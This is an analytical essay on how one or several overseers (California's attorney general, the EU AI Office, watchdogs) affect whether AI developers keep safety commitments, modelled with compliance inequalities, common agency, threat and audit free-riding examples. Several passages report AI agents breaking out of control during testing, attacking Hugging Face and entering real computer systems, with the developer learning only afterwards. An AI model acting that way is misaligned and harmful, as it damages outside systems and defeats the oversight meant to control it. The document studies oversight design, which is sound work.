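# Agreed or Divided Oversight: Which Makes AI Developers Keep Their Safety Commitments?

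## What agreement among overseers means, and when a developer keeps a commitment

Companies that build advanced AI models make safety commitments, which are stated duties to test a model, secure it, report on it or hold it back. Some are voluntary and some come from law. Several outside bodies often check whether the same company keeps its commitments. An overseer is any body that checks a developer and can harm its interests through penalties, refusals or publicity. It is an open question whether a developer keeps its commitments better when its overseers agree or when each judges and acts independently.

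Two bodies can check one commitment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI is to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three in each, with different mitigations for each tier. OpenAI presents the framework as its answer to both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. California's attorney general and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for the AI Act, can therefore each ask whether a model was assessed as promised. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June,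 GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

Overseers differ in what they can impose. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their makers. SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general can also use the state's general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, as he did when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ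 subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Standards bodies and outside evaluators typically cannot fine developers but can withhold a certificate or a favourable assessment, while the Midas Project can use only publicity.

### The developer's choice under one overseer

Economists describe the relation between a single overseer and a developer with a principal-agent model. One party (the principal) wants another (the agent) to act for it but cannot fully observe what the agent does. Here the overseer is the principal, and it wants the developer to test its AI model. The developer knows how thorough its tests were, while the overseer sees a report and whatever else it can obtain.

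The developer's choice then resembles any other decision about whether to break a rule. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the usual first approximation of the deterrent: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add lost reputation to the fine. The developer complies when

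*k* < *p* × (*F* + *L*)

Here *k* is the cost of keeping the commitment, including revenue lost while the model waits; *p* is the chance that the overseer discovers a breach and acts on it; *F* is the penalty; and *L* is the loss of reputation. (Darapaneni and colleagues wrote for firms under India's data-protection law, and their probability also includes the chance that a data breach happens at all. With a promise to test, skipping the test is itself the breach, so that factor drops out.)

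Suppose proper testing costs a developer $2 million, the penalty for skipping it is SB 53's maximum of $1 million, and getting caught would cost another $9 million in lost customers and staff. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the expected cost of skipping the tests is $1 million, so the developer skips them. At 30 per cent the expected cost is $3 million, so the developer runs them. The break-even chance is 20 per cent. Without the reputational loss, the developer would skip the tests even if discovery were certain, because the $1 million fine is less than the $2 million cost of testing. With a maximum fine this low, most of the deterrent has to come from something else.

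The maximum European fine is much higher. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* puts it at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million. Replacing SB 53's $1 million with that amount, and treating the two currencies as equal, lowers the break-even chance from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent.

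However, the maximum penalty is a poor guide to what a developer should expect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no system of governance can do more than reduce risk, so regulators struggle to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Many regulators also have enforcement policies that only require a firm to correct the failure for the future if it followed official guidance. The relevant *F* is the penalty a developer expects for its own lapse, which may be close to zero for a first lapse. KultureGeek reports that, as of December 2026, the Commission had imposed no sanction on OpenAI or Anthropic, another large developer, over incidents in which their models got into real computer systems during tests.

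Darapaneni and colleagues think it is better to raise the chance of detection than the fine. In their illustration, compliance costs 10 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), the maximum fine is 250 crore and the reputational loss is 100 crore. A 15 per cent chance of sanction makes the expected cost of a breach 52.5 crore, and any chance above 2.9 per cent is enough to secure compliance. They infer that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches is the binding constraint. This inference depends on their numbers, in which the fine is already large. In the formula itself, doubling *p* has exactly the same effect as doubling *F* + *L*. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability matters more than the punishment, and adds that none of the prominent theories explains why. Attitudes to risk could make one matter more than the other, because few boards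 would treat a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million, as the formula does.

In the same book, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient control is therefore 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 per cent, in one audit and about 69 per cent over three. The second figure is less reassuring for AI models, because a yearly audit that catches a fault on the third attempt does so long after the model is in use. OpenAI made the three releases in the Midas Project's complaint within about three months.

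The formula also applies the same probability to the fine and the lost reputation, though a developer can get bad publicity without any official finding. The Midas Project's accusation may have damaged OpenAI's reputation before any authority ruled on it. If exposure has its own, higher chance *q*, the condition becomes *k* < *pF* + *qL*. In the example above, a 10 per cent chance of a fine and a 50 per cent chance of exposure give an expected cost of $4.6 million, well above the cost of testing.

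A more serious limit is that the model assumes a developer that knows what it is doing and acts by choice. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's own account, repeated in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. A penalty acts on such failures indirectly, by giving the developer an incentive to monitor itself.

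Finally, compliance is narrower than safety. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask separately whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether the company will follow it. Only the second question concerns compliance, and publishing the framework doesn't answer either. The difference matters under SB 53 because developers write their own commitments. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini and her co-author. A developer can therefore satisfy the inequality by promising less, which lowers *k*, and an overseer that looks only at compliance will record an improvement.

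### Agreement on the standard, the findings or the penalty

When a developer has more than one overseer, "consensus" can mean that they agree on the standard (what the commitment requires), the findings (what the developer did) or the penalty (what should follow). Overseers who agree on one of these may still disagree on the others.

Much of the dispute over OpenAI's tiers is about the standard rather than the findings. The Midas Project points out that the tiers are absent. OpenAI points to evaluations it published under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and says that the newer document explains how its practices line up with particular legal requirements. Two overseers could accept all of this as fact and still disagree about whether evaluations under one document fulfill a promise made in another. The Midas Project adds that the older policy contains no assessment for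 loss of control, which would weaken OpenAI's case on either reading. Alaga and colleagues foresaw that when a commitment is imprecise or leaves out crucial information, two people can understand the developer's promise differently.

In Europe, lawyers disagree even about how far the AI Act reaches, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts some research and development done before a product is sold, but Article 55 requires providers of the riskier models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. It is therefore unclear which provision applies to an incident inside a test environment.

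Overseers who share a standard can still reach different findings if they have seen different evidence. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of questions and had received their answers by 24 November 2026. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody outside the two offices can tell how much their evidence overlaps. If it differs much, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same company even if both reason well.

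Officials can be equally alarmed by the same events and still want different remedies. California has asked a court for abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models (the most advanced ones) unless a third party oversees it.

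Each kind of agreement affects a different term of the compliance condition. A shared standard determines what the developer has to do, and therefore *k*. Shared findings affect *p*, and a shared view of the penalty affects *F*. No kind of agreement guarantees that the overseers are right. Alaga and colleagues rate agreement among experts as only weak evidence that a safety framework works, because the experts may be biased.

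### How many overseers, and what each one wants

Oversight is unified when there is one overseer, or when several decide as one. It is divided when two or more overseers are each free to reach and act on their own judgement. Overseers who agree on everything are still divided if any of them could have decided and acted differently.

A single regime can contain a lot of disagreement. The EU has an AI Board, a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum alongside its AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. Even if those members disagree, a developer that breaks the Act faces one Commission decision. Separate overseers can also agree. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that a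 bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general, including California's, sent Congress a joint letter urging it to regulate large AI models immediately. Each attorney general who signed kept the power to investigate or sue alone.

Theorists make the same distinction. Common agency is a principal-agent model in which several principals try to influence one agent, and *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) gives the example of several regulators overseeing a single entity. *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (2017) compares two principals who compete for an agent with two whose offers are combined. The combined offer fits the ordinary model with one principal. The compliance condition above therefore covers any number of overseers, provided that they pool their decisions and don't merely share an opinion.

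Overseers who act separately may care about different duties, or they may want opposite things. The Commission and California are an example of the first case. The Commission has asked developers how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market, while California has accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of misleading the public about its safeguards. A developer can hire outside testers and also describe its safeguards truthfully, so the two demands don't conflict, though they may require the same few engineers in the same week.

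In a conflict, anything the developer does to satisfy one overseer displeases the other. American politics comes close to this. President Trump opposes slowing AI development and signed an executive order aimed at blocking state safety laws, while Florida's attorney general wants frontier work to stop until someone independent supervises it. Two well-meaning technical bodies can also conflict, if one requires a developer to publish its test methods and the other forbids publication because attackers could learn from them.

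Remits can also overlap, making two overseers responsible for the same duty. Darapaneni and colleagues warn of a "fragmentation trap" in which regulators multiply until nobody is accountable, and they recommend naming a lead regulator. They offer this as a synthesis and have not measured it, and one could equally worry that a lone regulator may fail with no other to step in.

Agreement or division among overseers can change a developer's conduct through five parts of oversight. Pressure is the combined incentives the overseers put on the developer. Checking effort is the work each overseer puts into finding out what happened, and technical judgement is how well the overseers interpret what they find. Resistance to capture is their ability to avoid serving the interests of the companies they oversee. Strictness is how much they demand before they are satisfied.

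## Pressure from several overseers at once

A developer with several overseers adds up the penalties it expects from each. With two that act separately, the compliance condition becomes *k* < *p*₁*F*₁ + *p*₂*F*₂ + *qL*. Suppose again that proper testing costs $2 million, and leave reputation aside. A 30 per cent chance of a $1 million fine in California has an expected cost of $0.3 million, which isn't enough to make the developer run the tests. A 10 per cent chance of a $30 million fine in Europe adds $3 million, which brings the total above the cost of testing. Adding an overseer can therefore only strengthen the incentive to comply, provided that the others keep their penalties the same and no overseer penalises the developer for something another wants. Much of the theory of common agency concerns what happens when those conditions fail.

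### How separate overseers can weaken an incentive

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presents the general model. It distinguishes delegated common agency, in which several parties choose to hire the same agent (as when manufacturers share a broker), from intrinsic common agency, in which the agent already holds the decision and other parties try to influence it. Regulation is intrinsic, because a developer decides how to test its models whether or not anyone has asked it to. The paper gives similar examples of firms that answer to several levels of government or to agencies with narrow mandates.

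In the model, the principals see only an outcome, which the agent's action makes more or less likely. Each principal announces a schedule of payments and charges that depends on the outcome, without coordinating with the others, and the agent responds to the sum of the schedules. Each principal can therefore offset the others' schedules and set the total it prefers. If one overseer pays the developer 5 for a clean safety record and another thinks the total should be 3, the second can charge the developer 2 for the same record.

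The principals never overpay for the conduct they get, because any one of them could cut the waste and keep the saving. But the conduct is often not what they would have chosen together. Bernheim and Whinston prove that separate principals do as well as united ones if the agent already wants what they jointly want, has no preference among its possible actions, or is indifferent to risk. Otherwise, they generally do worse. *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* confirms part of this in a later model with two principals, where separate and combined offers lead to the same outcome only if the agent is indifferent to risk.

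When an agent chooses how much effort to make, principals who act separately usually get too little effort from it. Stronger incentives expose the agent to more risk, and the principals have to compensate it for that risk. With *J* principals, each weighs only 1/*J* of the gain from extra effort against the full cost of getting it.

A standard linear version of the model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let *s* be the share of the value of better results that the developer itself gains or loses, and let *R* measure how costly it is to load risk onto the developer. *R* is larger when the developer dislikes risk more, when results depend more on luck, or when extra effort becomes expensive quickly. An overseer with a fraction *b* of the total stake in the results sets its own part of the incentive at *b* − *Rs*. The fractions sum to one, so adding up over *n* overseers gives *s* = 1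 − *nRs*, or

*s* = 1 / (1 + *nR*)

With *R* = 0.5, a single overseer makes the developer bear 67 per cent of the value of its results, two separate overseers 50 per cent, and five 29 per cent. An overseer with a small stake may even weaken the developer's incentive. If two overseers hold 80 and 20 per cent of the stake, they contribute 0.55 and −0.05 to the incentive. The second overseer benefits from good results, but it also profits from selling the developer some insurance, which slightly offsets the incentive the first one provides.

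That last result shows how much the model depends on payments. California cannot refund a fine imposed in Brussels, and neither authority compensates OpenAI for the risk of being fined. An overseer that can only punish has no direct way to undo another's punishment, and it bears little of the cost that makes Bernheim and Whinston's principals hold back. Overseers have a similar reason to hold back if the developer can leave. A company that faces heavy penalties in one jurisdiction might withhold its models there, which would be a loss for every overseer who wanted them available on safe terms.

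Many safety commitments also fit the model's main exception. In the model, separate principals do worse only if the agent adjusts its conduct smoothly. If the agent has only a few options, and the one the principals jointly prefer is much better than the rest, separate principals can still obtain it. A promise to run a particular evaluation before release is close to a yes-or-no choice. A developer can vary how hard it looks for dangerous capabilities, so I'd expect more slippage on a promise to look hard for them, consistent with the theory.

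Bernheim and Whinston also consider remedies short of full cooperation. In one, the principals make their offers to an intermediary, which alone deals with the agent. This fails if the principals can still approach the agent directly, because each would go back to adjusting the total. By this reasoning, naming a lead regulator for AI changes little if the other regulators keep their own powers over the developer.

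*Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (Dixit, 1997) applies common agency to government, and argues that public bodies answer to several principals with different goals. Each principal wants the agent's limited effort for its own goal, so it rewards work on that goal and discourages work on the others. These incentives partly cancel, leaving the agent with weak incentives overall, even though every principal wanted strong ones. *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (Dixit, 2002), a later review, compares the theory with case studies and empirical work. Its evidence comes from public organisations, whose staff rarely stand to make large sums from a product launch, so it applies only loosely to AI developers.

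Other models reach the opposite conclusion. Carrasco (2010), in *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, finds that an agent who reports to two regulators faces stronger incentives after the fact than an agent who reports to one, which encourages the agent to invest beforehand in assets useful only within that relationship. A developer's equivalent might be a secure test facility built to one regime's specifications. Principals with diverging aims also don't always need to merge. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which the monitoring of one task depends on the outcome of another. If the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as it gets richer, the principals then coordinate their incentives voluntarily, and the agent treats its tasks as complements. *Principles versus principal* adds clawbacks (taking back rewards already paid) and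 sketches an application to regulatory compliance.

### Freedom through deadlock

An agent can benefit from divided principals because they give it weak incentives or because they cannot act at all. Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, model the second case with a US agency whose policy the president and Congress can overturn only by agreeing on a replacement. The agency can safely choose any policy they cannot agree to change, and there are more such policies when their preferences are further apart.

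Suppose two bodies must jointly approve any rule on how much a developer publishes about its test methods, from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). A security body prefers 2 and a transparency body prefers 8. If the developer publishes at any level from 2 to 8, every possible change would make at least one body worse off, so no rule passes. If it publishes at level 1, both bodies would gain from a move to 2, so they approve a rule requiring it. If the bodies instead preferred 4 and 6, the range in which the developer is safe from a new rule would shrink from six units to two.

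The range depends on who has to consent. *Shipan*, adambrown.info's reading notes on a political scientist's model of Congress, gives two cases. In the first, a committee decides whether to send a bill to the full chamber, which will amend it to its own liking. If the committee's ideal policy is 5, the chamber's is 10 and the agency's is 3, the committee prefers 3 to 10, so it sends no bill and the agency gets its way. In the second case, the committee always sends a bill, so the chamber gets 10 whatever the agency prefers.

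AI developers in the United States face both arrangements. A federal safety statute normally needs the agreement of Congress and the president, while a state attorney general can sue alone. Deadlock in Washington therefore spares developers new federal duties, but it doesn't stop a state from enforcing a law it already has.

### Threats that add up and threats that cancel

Madsen and Prat (March 2026), in *Competing Powers*, study principals who influence an agent through threats alone, which is closer to the position of most AI overseers. Their subject is states and firms under geopolitical pressure. Translated to oversight, the model has three stages:

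1. Each overseer commits to a punishment for every course of action the developer might take. Overseer *i* can choose any punishment from zero up to its power, *P*ᵢ.
2. The developer sees the threats and chooses the action that costs it least, counting both the action itself and the punishments.
3. The overseers carry out their threats.

Threats sustain an outcome if the developer chooses it and neither overseer could get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own threats. Theorem 1 in the paper concerns which outcomes threats can sustain, including those that need both overseers' power. This section gives the condition for these outcomes with two overseers, using different notation from the paper's, and derives it from the three stages.

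Let *L*(*a*) be what action *a* costs the developer compared with doing as it pleases, and let *u*ᵢ(*a*) be its value to overseer *i*. Consider an outcome *a*\* that costs the developer more than either overseer could inflict alone. Threats can sustain it if and only if

*L*(*a*\*) ≤ *P*₁ + *P*₂

*u*₁(*a*\*) ≥ *u*₁(*a*) for every *a* with *L*(*a*) + *P*₂ < *L*(*a*\*)

*u*₂(*a*\*) ≥ *u*₂(*a*) for every *a* with *L*(*a*) + *P*₁ < *L*(*a*\*)

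The first line holds because the developer can always do nothing and take both punishments. The other two rule out a particular kind of defection. Suppose overseer 1 prefers some cheaper action *a*. It can stop threatening *a* and threaten everything else as severely as possible. The developer then loses at most *L*(*a*) + *P*₂ by choosing *a*, even if overseer 2 punishes it in full. If that is less than *L*(*a*\*), the developer switches, because every alternative still costs at least *L*(*a*\*). So an outcome that needs both powers survives only if neither overseer would rather release the developer from it in exchange for something cheaper. (The "if" direction assumes that the developer breaks ties in favour of *a*\* and has more than one way of doing almost nothing.)

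An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from Madsen and Prat, shows what this means for different kinds of disagreement. Two overseers have powers of 6 and 4, in millions of dollars. The developer spends *x* on testing, *y* on security and *w* on waste that benefits nobody, so its loss is *x* + *y* + *w*.

| What the overseers value | Largest loss that threats can sustain | Spending at that loss |
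|---|---|---|
| Both value *x* + *y* | 10 | Any split of 10 between testing and security |
| The stronger values *x*, the weaker values *y* | 10 | *x* = 6, *y* = 4 |
| The stronger values *x* − *y*, the weaker values *y* − *x* | 6 | *x* = 4, *y* = 2 |

When both overseers value all safety spending, each can threaten its full punishment unless total spending reaches 10. The developer loses 10 whether it complies or refuses, so a slightly lower demand would make it strictly prefer to comply. Neither overseer wants lower spending, so the condition holds.

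With separate remits, the testing overseer threatens a punishment of 6 unless *x* reaches 6, and the security overseer threatens 4 unless *y* reaches 4. If both punished the developer in full, it would lose 10. Testing beyond 6 would make it lose more than 6, and a full punishment from the security overseer would bring the total above 10. Security beyond 4 would make it lose more than 4, plus up to 6 from the testing overseer. Neither overseer can gain by changing its threat, so together they get as much out of the developer as a merged body would.

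Separate overseers lose control over how spending is split between testing and security. Suppose they aimed for 7 of testing and 3 of security. The security overseer could offer to accept 3.5 of security and no testing, which would cost the developer at most 3.5 + 6 = 9.5. The developer would take the offer, and the planned split would fail. At a total of 10, the only split that withstands such offers is 6 of testing and 4 of security. A merged overseer could put 8 into security if the danger lay there, while separate overseers divide the spending according to their power to punish.

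Opposed overseers are much weaker. For example, a plan with 5 of testing and 2 of security gives the developer a loss of 7. The security overseer would prefer the developer to do nothing, since that would raise *y* − *x* from −3 to 0. It can threaten to penalize everything except inaction, and the developer can then do nothing and lose at most the 6 that the testing overseer can impose. If the plan has more security than testing, the testing overseer can do the same, leaving the developer with a loss of at most 4. If the two are equal, the testing overseer can offer to accept 1 of testing alone, for a loss of at most 5. Every plan with a loss above 6 fails for one of these reasons.

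The opposed pair may get less than 6. In every outcome they can sustain, spending on testing exceeds spending on security by exactly 2, the difference between their powers. The developer might spend 4 on testing and 2 on security, or 2 on testing and nothing on security. Overseers with a combined power of 10 may therefore get only 2 of safety work. Conflict weakens the pressure in this example, because one overseer loses when the other gains. Separate remits alone would not weaken it.

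### What the threat model leaves out

The theorem identifies the outcomes that threats can sustain, not the one that will occur. Even two overseers who both value *x* + *y* could get stuck at a total of 3. Suppose the weaker one threatens 4 against every total except 0 and 3, while the stronger threatens 6 against every total except 3. The developer chooses 3. If the stronger overseer demanded more, the developer would lose over 3 + 4 = 7 by complying, so it would do nothing and lose 6. If the weaker one demanded more, the developer would lose over 3 + 6 = 9 by complying, so it would stay at 3 and lose at most 7. Both overseers would prefer 10, but neither can bring that about alone. Multiple equilibria are common in this literature. *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2001), for example, finds many in common agency games with complete information.

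It would be odd for a regulator to punish a company for testing too much, though a standards body could come close by refusing to certify any procedure but its own. Two overseers can share an aim without coordinating their demands, so they may still need to talk to each other to achieve it.

Regulators can usually penalise only breaches of the rules they enforce, up to a legal maximum, whereas states in a geopolitical contest can threaten almost anything. This removes some of the sabotage in the third case, because a security agency that dislikes spending on testing cannot fine a developer for testing. Conflicts between overseers' rules should therefore matter more for AI developers than conflicts between their preferences. The Commission's demands and California's do not contradict each other, so their pressure can add up.

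The model also takes each overseer's power as given, but political opponents may try to reduce it. President Trump's executive order against state safety laws is one such attempt. In the example, if the weaker overseer lost its power of 4, the most that anyone could extract from the developer would fall from 10 to 6, however closely the two overseers had agreed.

The model also makes the strong assumption that overseers can commit to their punishments. As with the fine *F*, *P* should be the punishment the developer actually expects. The model further assumes that overseers see the developer's conduct perfectly, which AI overseers do not. *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* (Dutta, Levine and Modica, 2018) drops the assumption of perfect observation and makes it costly to commit to incentives. Its basic model with two principals has a single equilibrium, in which both typically randomise,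 and principals who are more alike compete more aggressively. Similarity between overseers therefore increases their rivalry in this model, whereas in the example above it lets them combine their power.

Finally, adding the overseers' powers together can count the same harm twice. Each overseer's power includes the damage it can do to a developer's reputation, but a customer who leaves after a finding in Brussels cannot leave again after one in California. Suppose the power of 6 consists of a fine of 3 and a reputational loss of 3, and the power of 4 consists of a fine of 1 and the same reputational loss. Even if the overseers agree completely, they can inflict a total loss of only 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, rather than 10.

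## Who does the checking: effort and free-riding among overseers

The chance of discovery in the compliance condition, *p*, depends on checking that somebody has to pay for. An overseer needs access, staff and time to find out whether a developer ran its promised tests. If another overseer is likely to find out and share the answer, the first can save the expense by leaving the work to the other, which economists call free-riding.

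### Two overseers who want the same thing

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models free-riding with two congressional committees and a government agency, and remarks that a modified version could describe several regulators and a firm. The agency carries out a project whose cost depends partly on circumstances only it knows and partly on how hard it tries to save money. The committees see the total cost but can't tell bad luck from slack. The game has four steps:

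1. The agency learns its circumstances.
2. Each committee decides, at the same time as the other, whether to pay *C* for an audit. An audit reveals the agency's circumstances with probability π and otherwise reveals nothing.
3. Both committees see the result of every audit, whoever paid for it.
4. Each committee offers the agency its own rewards, which depend on the project's cost, and the agency decides how hard to work.

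Both committees value the project and want it done cheaply. Gailmard leaves out conflict on purpose, to isolate the effect of having two overseers.

A successful audit is worth more to separate committees than to merged ones. Suppose an agency would put in effort of 1 if the committees knew its costs. Without that knowledge, merged committees might settle for 0.8, because paying a high-cost agency to work harder tempts low-cost agencies to pose as high-cost ones. Separate committees each reduce effort by 0.2 for this reason, so it falls to 0.6. A successful audit can restore effort to 1 in either case, a gain of 0.4 for separate committees and 0.2 for merged ones.

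Overseers may do too few audits because the one who pays for an audit bears its full cost, *C*, while both benefit. Let *V* be the value to each overseer of knowing the truth, and π the chance that an audit reveals it. The first audit is worth π*V* to each overseer. A second audit helps only if the first fails, so it is worth π(1 − π)*V* to each. An overseer will pay for the second audit if π(1 − π)*V* exceeds *C*, but together they would want it whenever 2π(1 − π)*V* exceeds *C*. If *C* lies between those two values, they do one audit too few. The same gap exists for the first audit, so they may do none even when one would be worthwhile.

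In an adapted example, a developer may have skipped its promised tests, and two overseers each place a value of 10 on finding out. An audit costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.6, so the first audit is worth 6 to the overseer who pays for it. A second audit raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.84. That increase is worth 4.8 to the two overseers together, which is more than the audit costs, but only 2.4 to each of them, so neither pays for it.

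There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each overseer audits with probability 5/6. The expected benefit of an audit then equals its cost: 5/6 × 2.4 + 1/6 × 6 = 3. Each overseer has a 50 per cent chance of auditing successfully, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent.

Suppose skipping the tests saves the developer 7, and it pays a single penalty of 9 if either audit succeeds.

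| What the overseers do | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Overseers' joint gain after audit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audits and the other relies on it | 0.60 | 5.40 | 9.0 |
| Each audits with probability 5/6 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 10.0 |
| Both audit | 0.84 | 7.56 | 10.8 |

The developer is deterred only if two audits are certain, and overseers who decide separately won't provide them. They already agree on the standard and the penalty and share everything they find, so more agreement of that kind would change nothing. Promises to audit wouldn't help either, because each overseer would save 3 by breaking its promise and lose only 2.4. They need a binding decision about who audits, which would make their oversight unified in this respect.

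The example assumes that each overseer values the truth at 10 whether or not the developer complied. An overseer that cared only about catching breaches would have no reason to audit a developer it expected to comply. The developer could then skip its tests without being caught, so such an overseer has to commit in advance to auditing.

### Why a better audit method can lead to less checking

Gailmard shows that more reliable audits widen the range of costs at which overseers check too little. With π = 0.6 and *V* = 10, they audit too little if an audit costs between 2.4 and 4.8, or between 6 and 12. With π = 0.9, the ranges are 0.9 to 1.8 and 9 to 18, which are wider in total. This happens because a more reliable audit benefits the other overseer more, and the overseer deciding whether to pay for it ignores that benefit.

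Even with a wider range, some improvements help. At a cost of 3, raising π from 0.6 to 0.9 solves the problem in the example, because one audit then detects a breach 90 per cent of the time and a second is no longer worth its cost, even to the overseers jointly.

But a smaller improvement can reduce detection. Suppose an audit costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.70. A second audit is worth 2.1 to the overseer who pays for it, so both overseers audit and the chance of detection is 0.91. If the success probability rises to 0.75, the second audit is worth only 1.875, so one overseer stops and detection falls to 0.75. The overseers' joint gain drops from 14.2 to 13. The expected penalty drops from 8.19 to 6.75, so the developer that saves 7 by skipping its tests now skips them. Merged overseers would have kept both audits, and detection would have risen.

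The mixed equilibrium avoids this fall, although Gailmard claims that no choice of equilibrium does. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of detection is 1 − (*C*/π*V*)², which always rises with π. After the improvement, each overseer would audit with probability 0.98, the chance of detection would be 0.93 and the joint gain would be 14.7. The fall therefore occurs only if the overseers settle into one auditing and the other relying on it. This seems plausible for AI, where a government institute with a good testing team could easily become the body whose results everyone else waits for.

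### Credit, secrecy and taking turns

Some benefits of an audit go only to the overseer that does it. Gailmard is thinking of the publicity a committee earns by exposing waste. In the example with a cost of 3, the benefit of the second audit falls short of that cost by 0.6, so a small private reward is enough. If the overseer gets the reward only when its audit succeeds, which happens 60 per cent of the time, the reward has to be worth more than 1. If overseers who both succeed split the credit, it has to be worth more than about 1.43. With a large enough reward, both overseers audit and the developer complies.

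Credit can also lead overseers to run wasteful audits. With π = 0.9, a second audit adds 1.8 to the overseers' joint benefit but costs 3. An overseer that earned more than 2.1 in publicity from the audit would still run it. Gailmard counts that publicity as a benefit to the overseer, though the public, which pays for the audit, might not.

Specialising in oversight can make free-riding worse, because a committee that does nothing else puts more weight on the shared benefits of auditing and less on the private ones. This widens the gap between what it would do alone and what the committees would do together. Gailmard cites earlier research on Congress as suggestive evidence. It found that specialised oversight committees had less developed information networks than committees that wrote legislation or allocated money. An AI evaluator that passes confidential warnings to other bodies may have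 a similar problem, since it can get little public credit for them.

Secrecy also reduces free-riding. Gailmard assumes that every finding reaches both overseers, and suggests partial leakage as an extension. In the two-audit example, suppose each finding reaches the other overseer with probability *l*. A second audit is then worth 6 − 3.6*l* to the overseer who conducts it, so both audit as long as *l* is below 5/6. With *l* = 0.8, the chance that at least one finds a breach rises to 0.84, and the overseers' joint gain is 9.84, compared with 9 when they share everything and only one audits. Under complete secrecy, the chance of catching the developer is still 0.84, but each overseer learns only what it finds itself, so the joint gain falls to 6.

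Taking turns doesn't help by itself. If the first overseer audits and finds nothing, the second will audit too, because its own audit is then worth 6 and costs 3. The first overseer can anticipate this. It gets 8.4 − 3 = 5.4 if it audits and 6 if it leaves the audit to the second, so it waits, and detection stays at 0.60. Gailmard likewise expects the problem to survive when committees move in sequence. If the overseers could instead bind themselves to a rule under which one audits first and the other audits only if the first finds nothing, detection would be 0.84 at an expected cost of 4.2, compared with 6 for two simultaneous audits.

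### When separate regulators monitor more

Overseers don't always free-ride. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) describes two regulators who monitor a firm more when they don't coordinate. The firm knows its own costs better than they do. It can work to reduce them, or it can inflate them and keep the difference, which the paper calls self-dealing. For example, it can buy supplies at high prices from a company its manager owns. To limit self-dealing, the regulators can monitor the firm and recover some of the money, or they can set a demanding target for its total cost.

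In the paper's leading example, overall monitoring equals the two regulators' efforts multiplied together. The results for each type of firm depend on a ratio that reflects how much the regulators lose because of its private information. Setting this ratio to 0.3 for illustration gives the following results.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Effort to reduce costs | Self-dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
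| Two, fully coordinated | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Two, with joint monitoring but separate payments | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Two, with separate monitoring and payments | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.15 |

Regulators who monitor separately do at least three times as much monitoring as the fully coordinated pair, and self-dealing is lower than under one regulator. If the two coordinate their monitoring but not their payments, self-dealing is higher than under one regulator.

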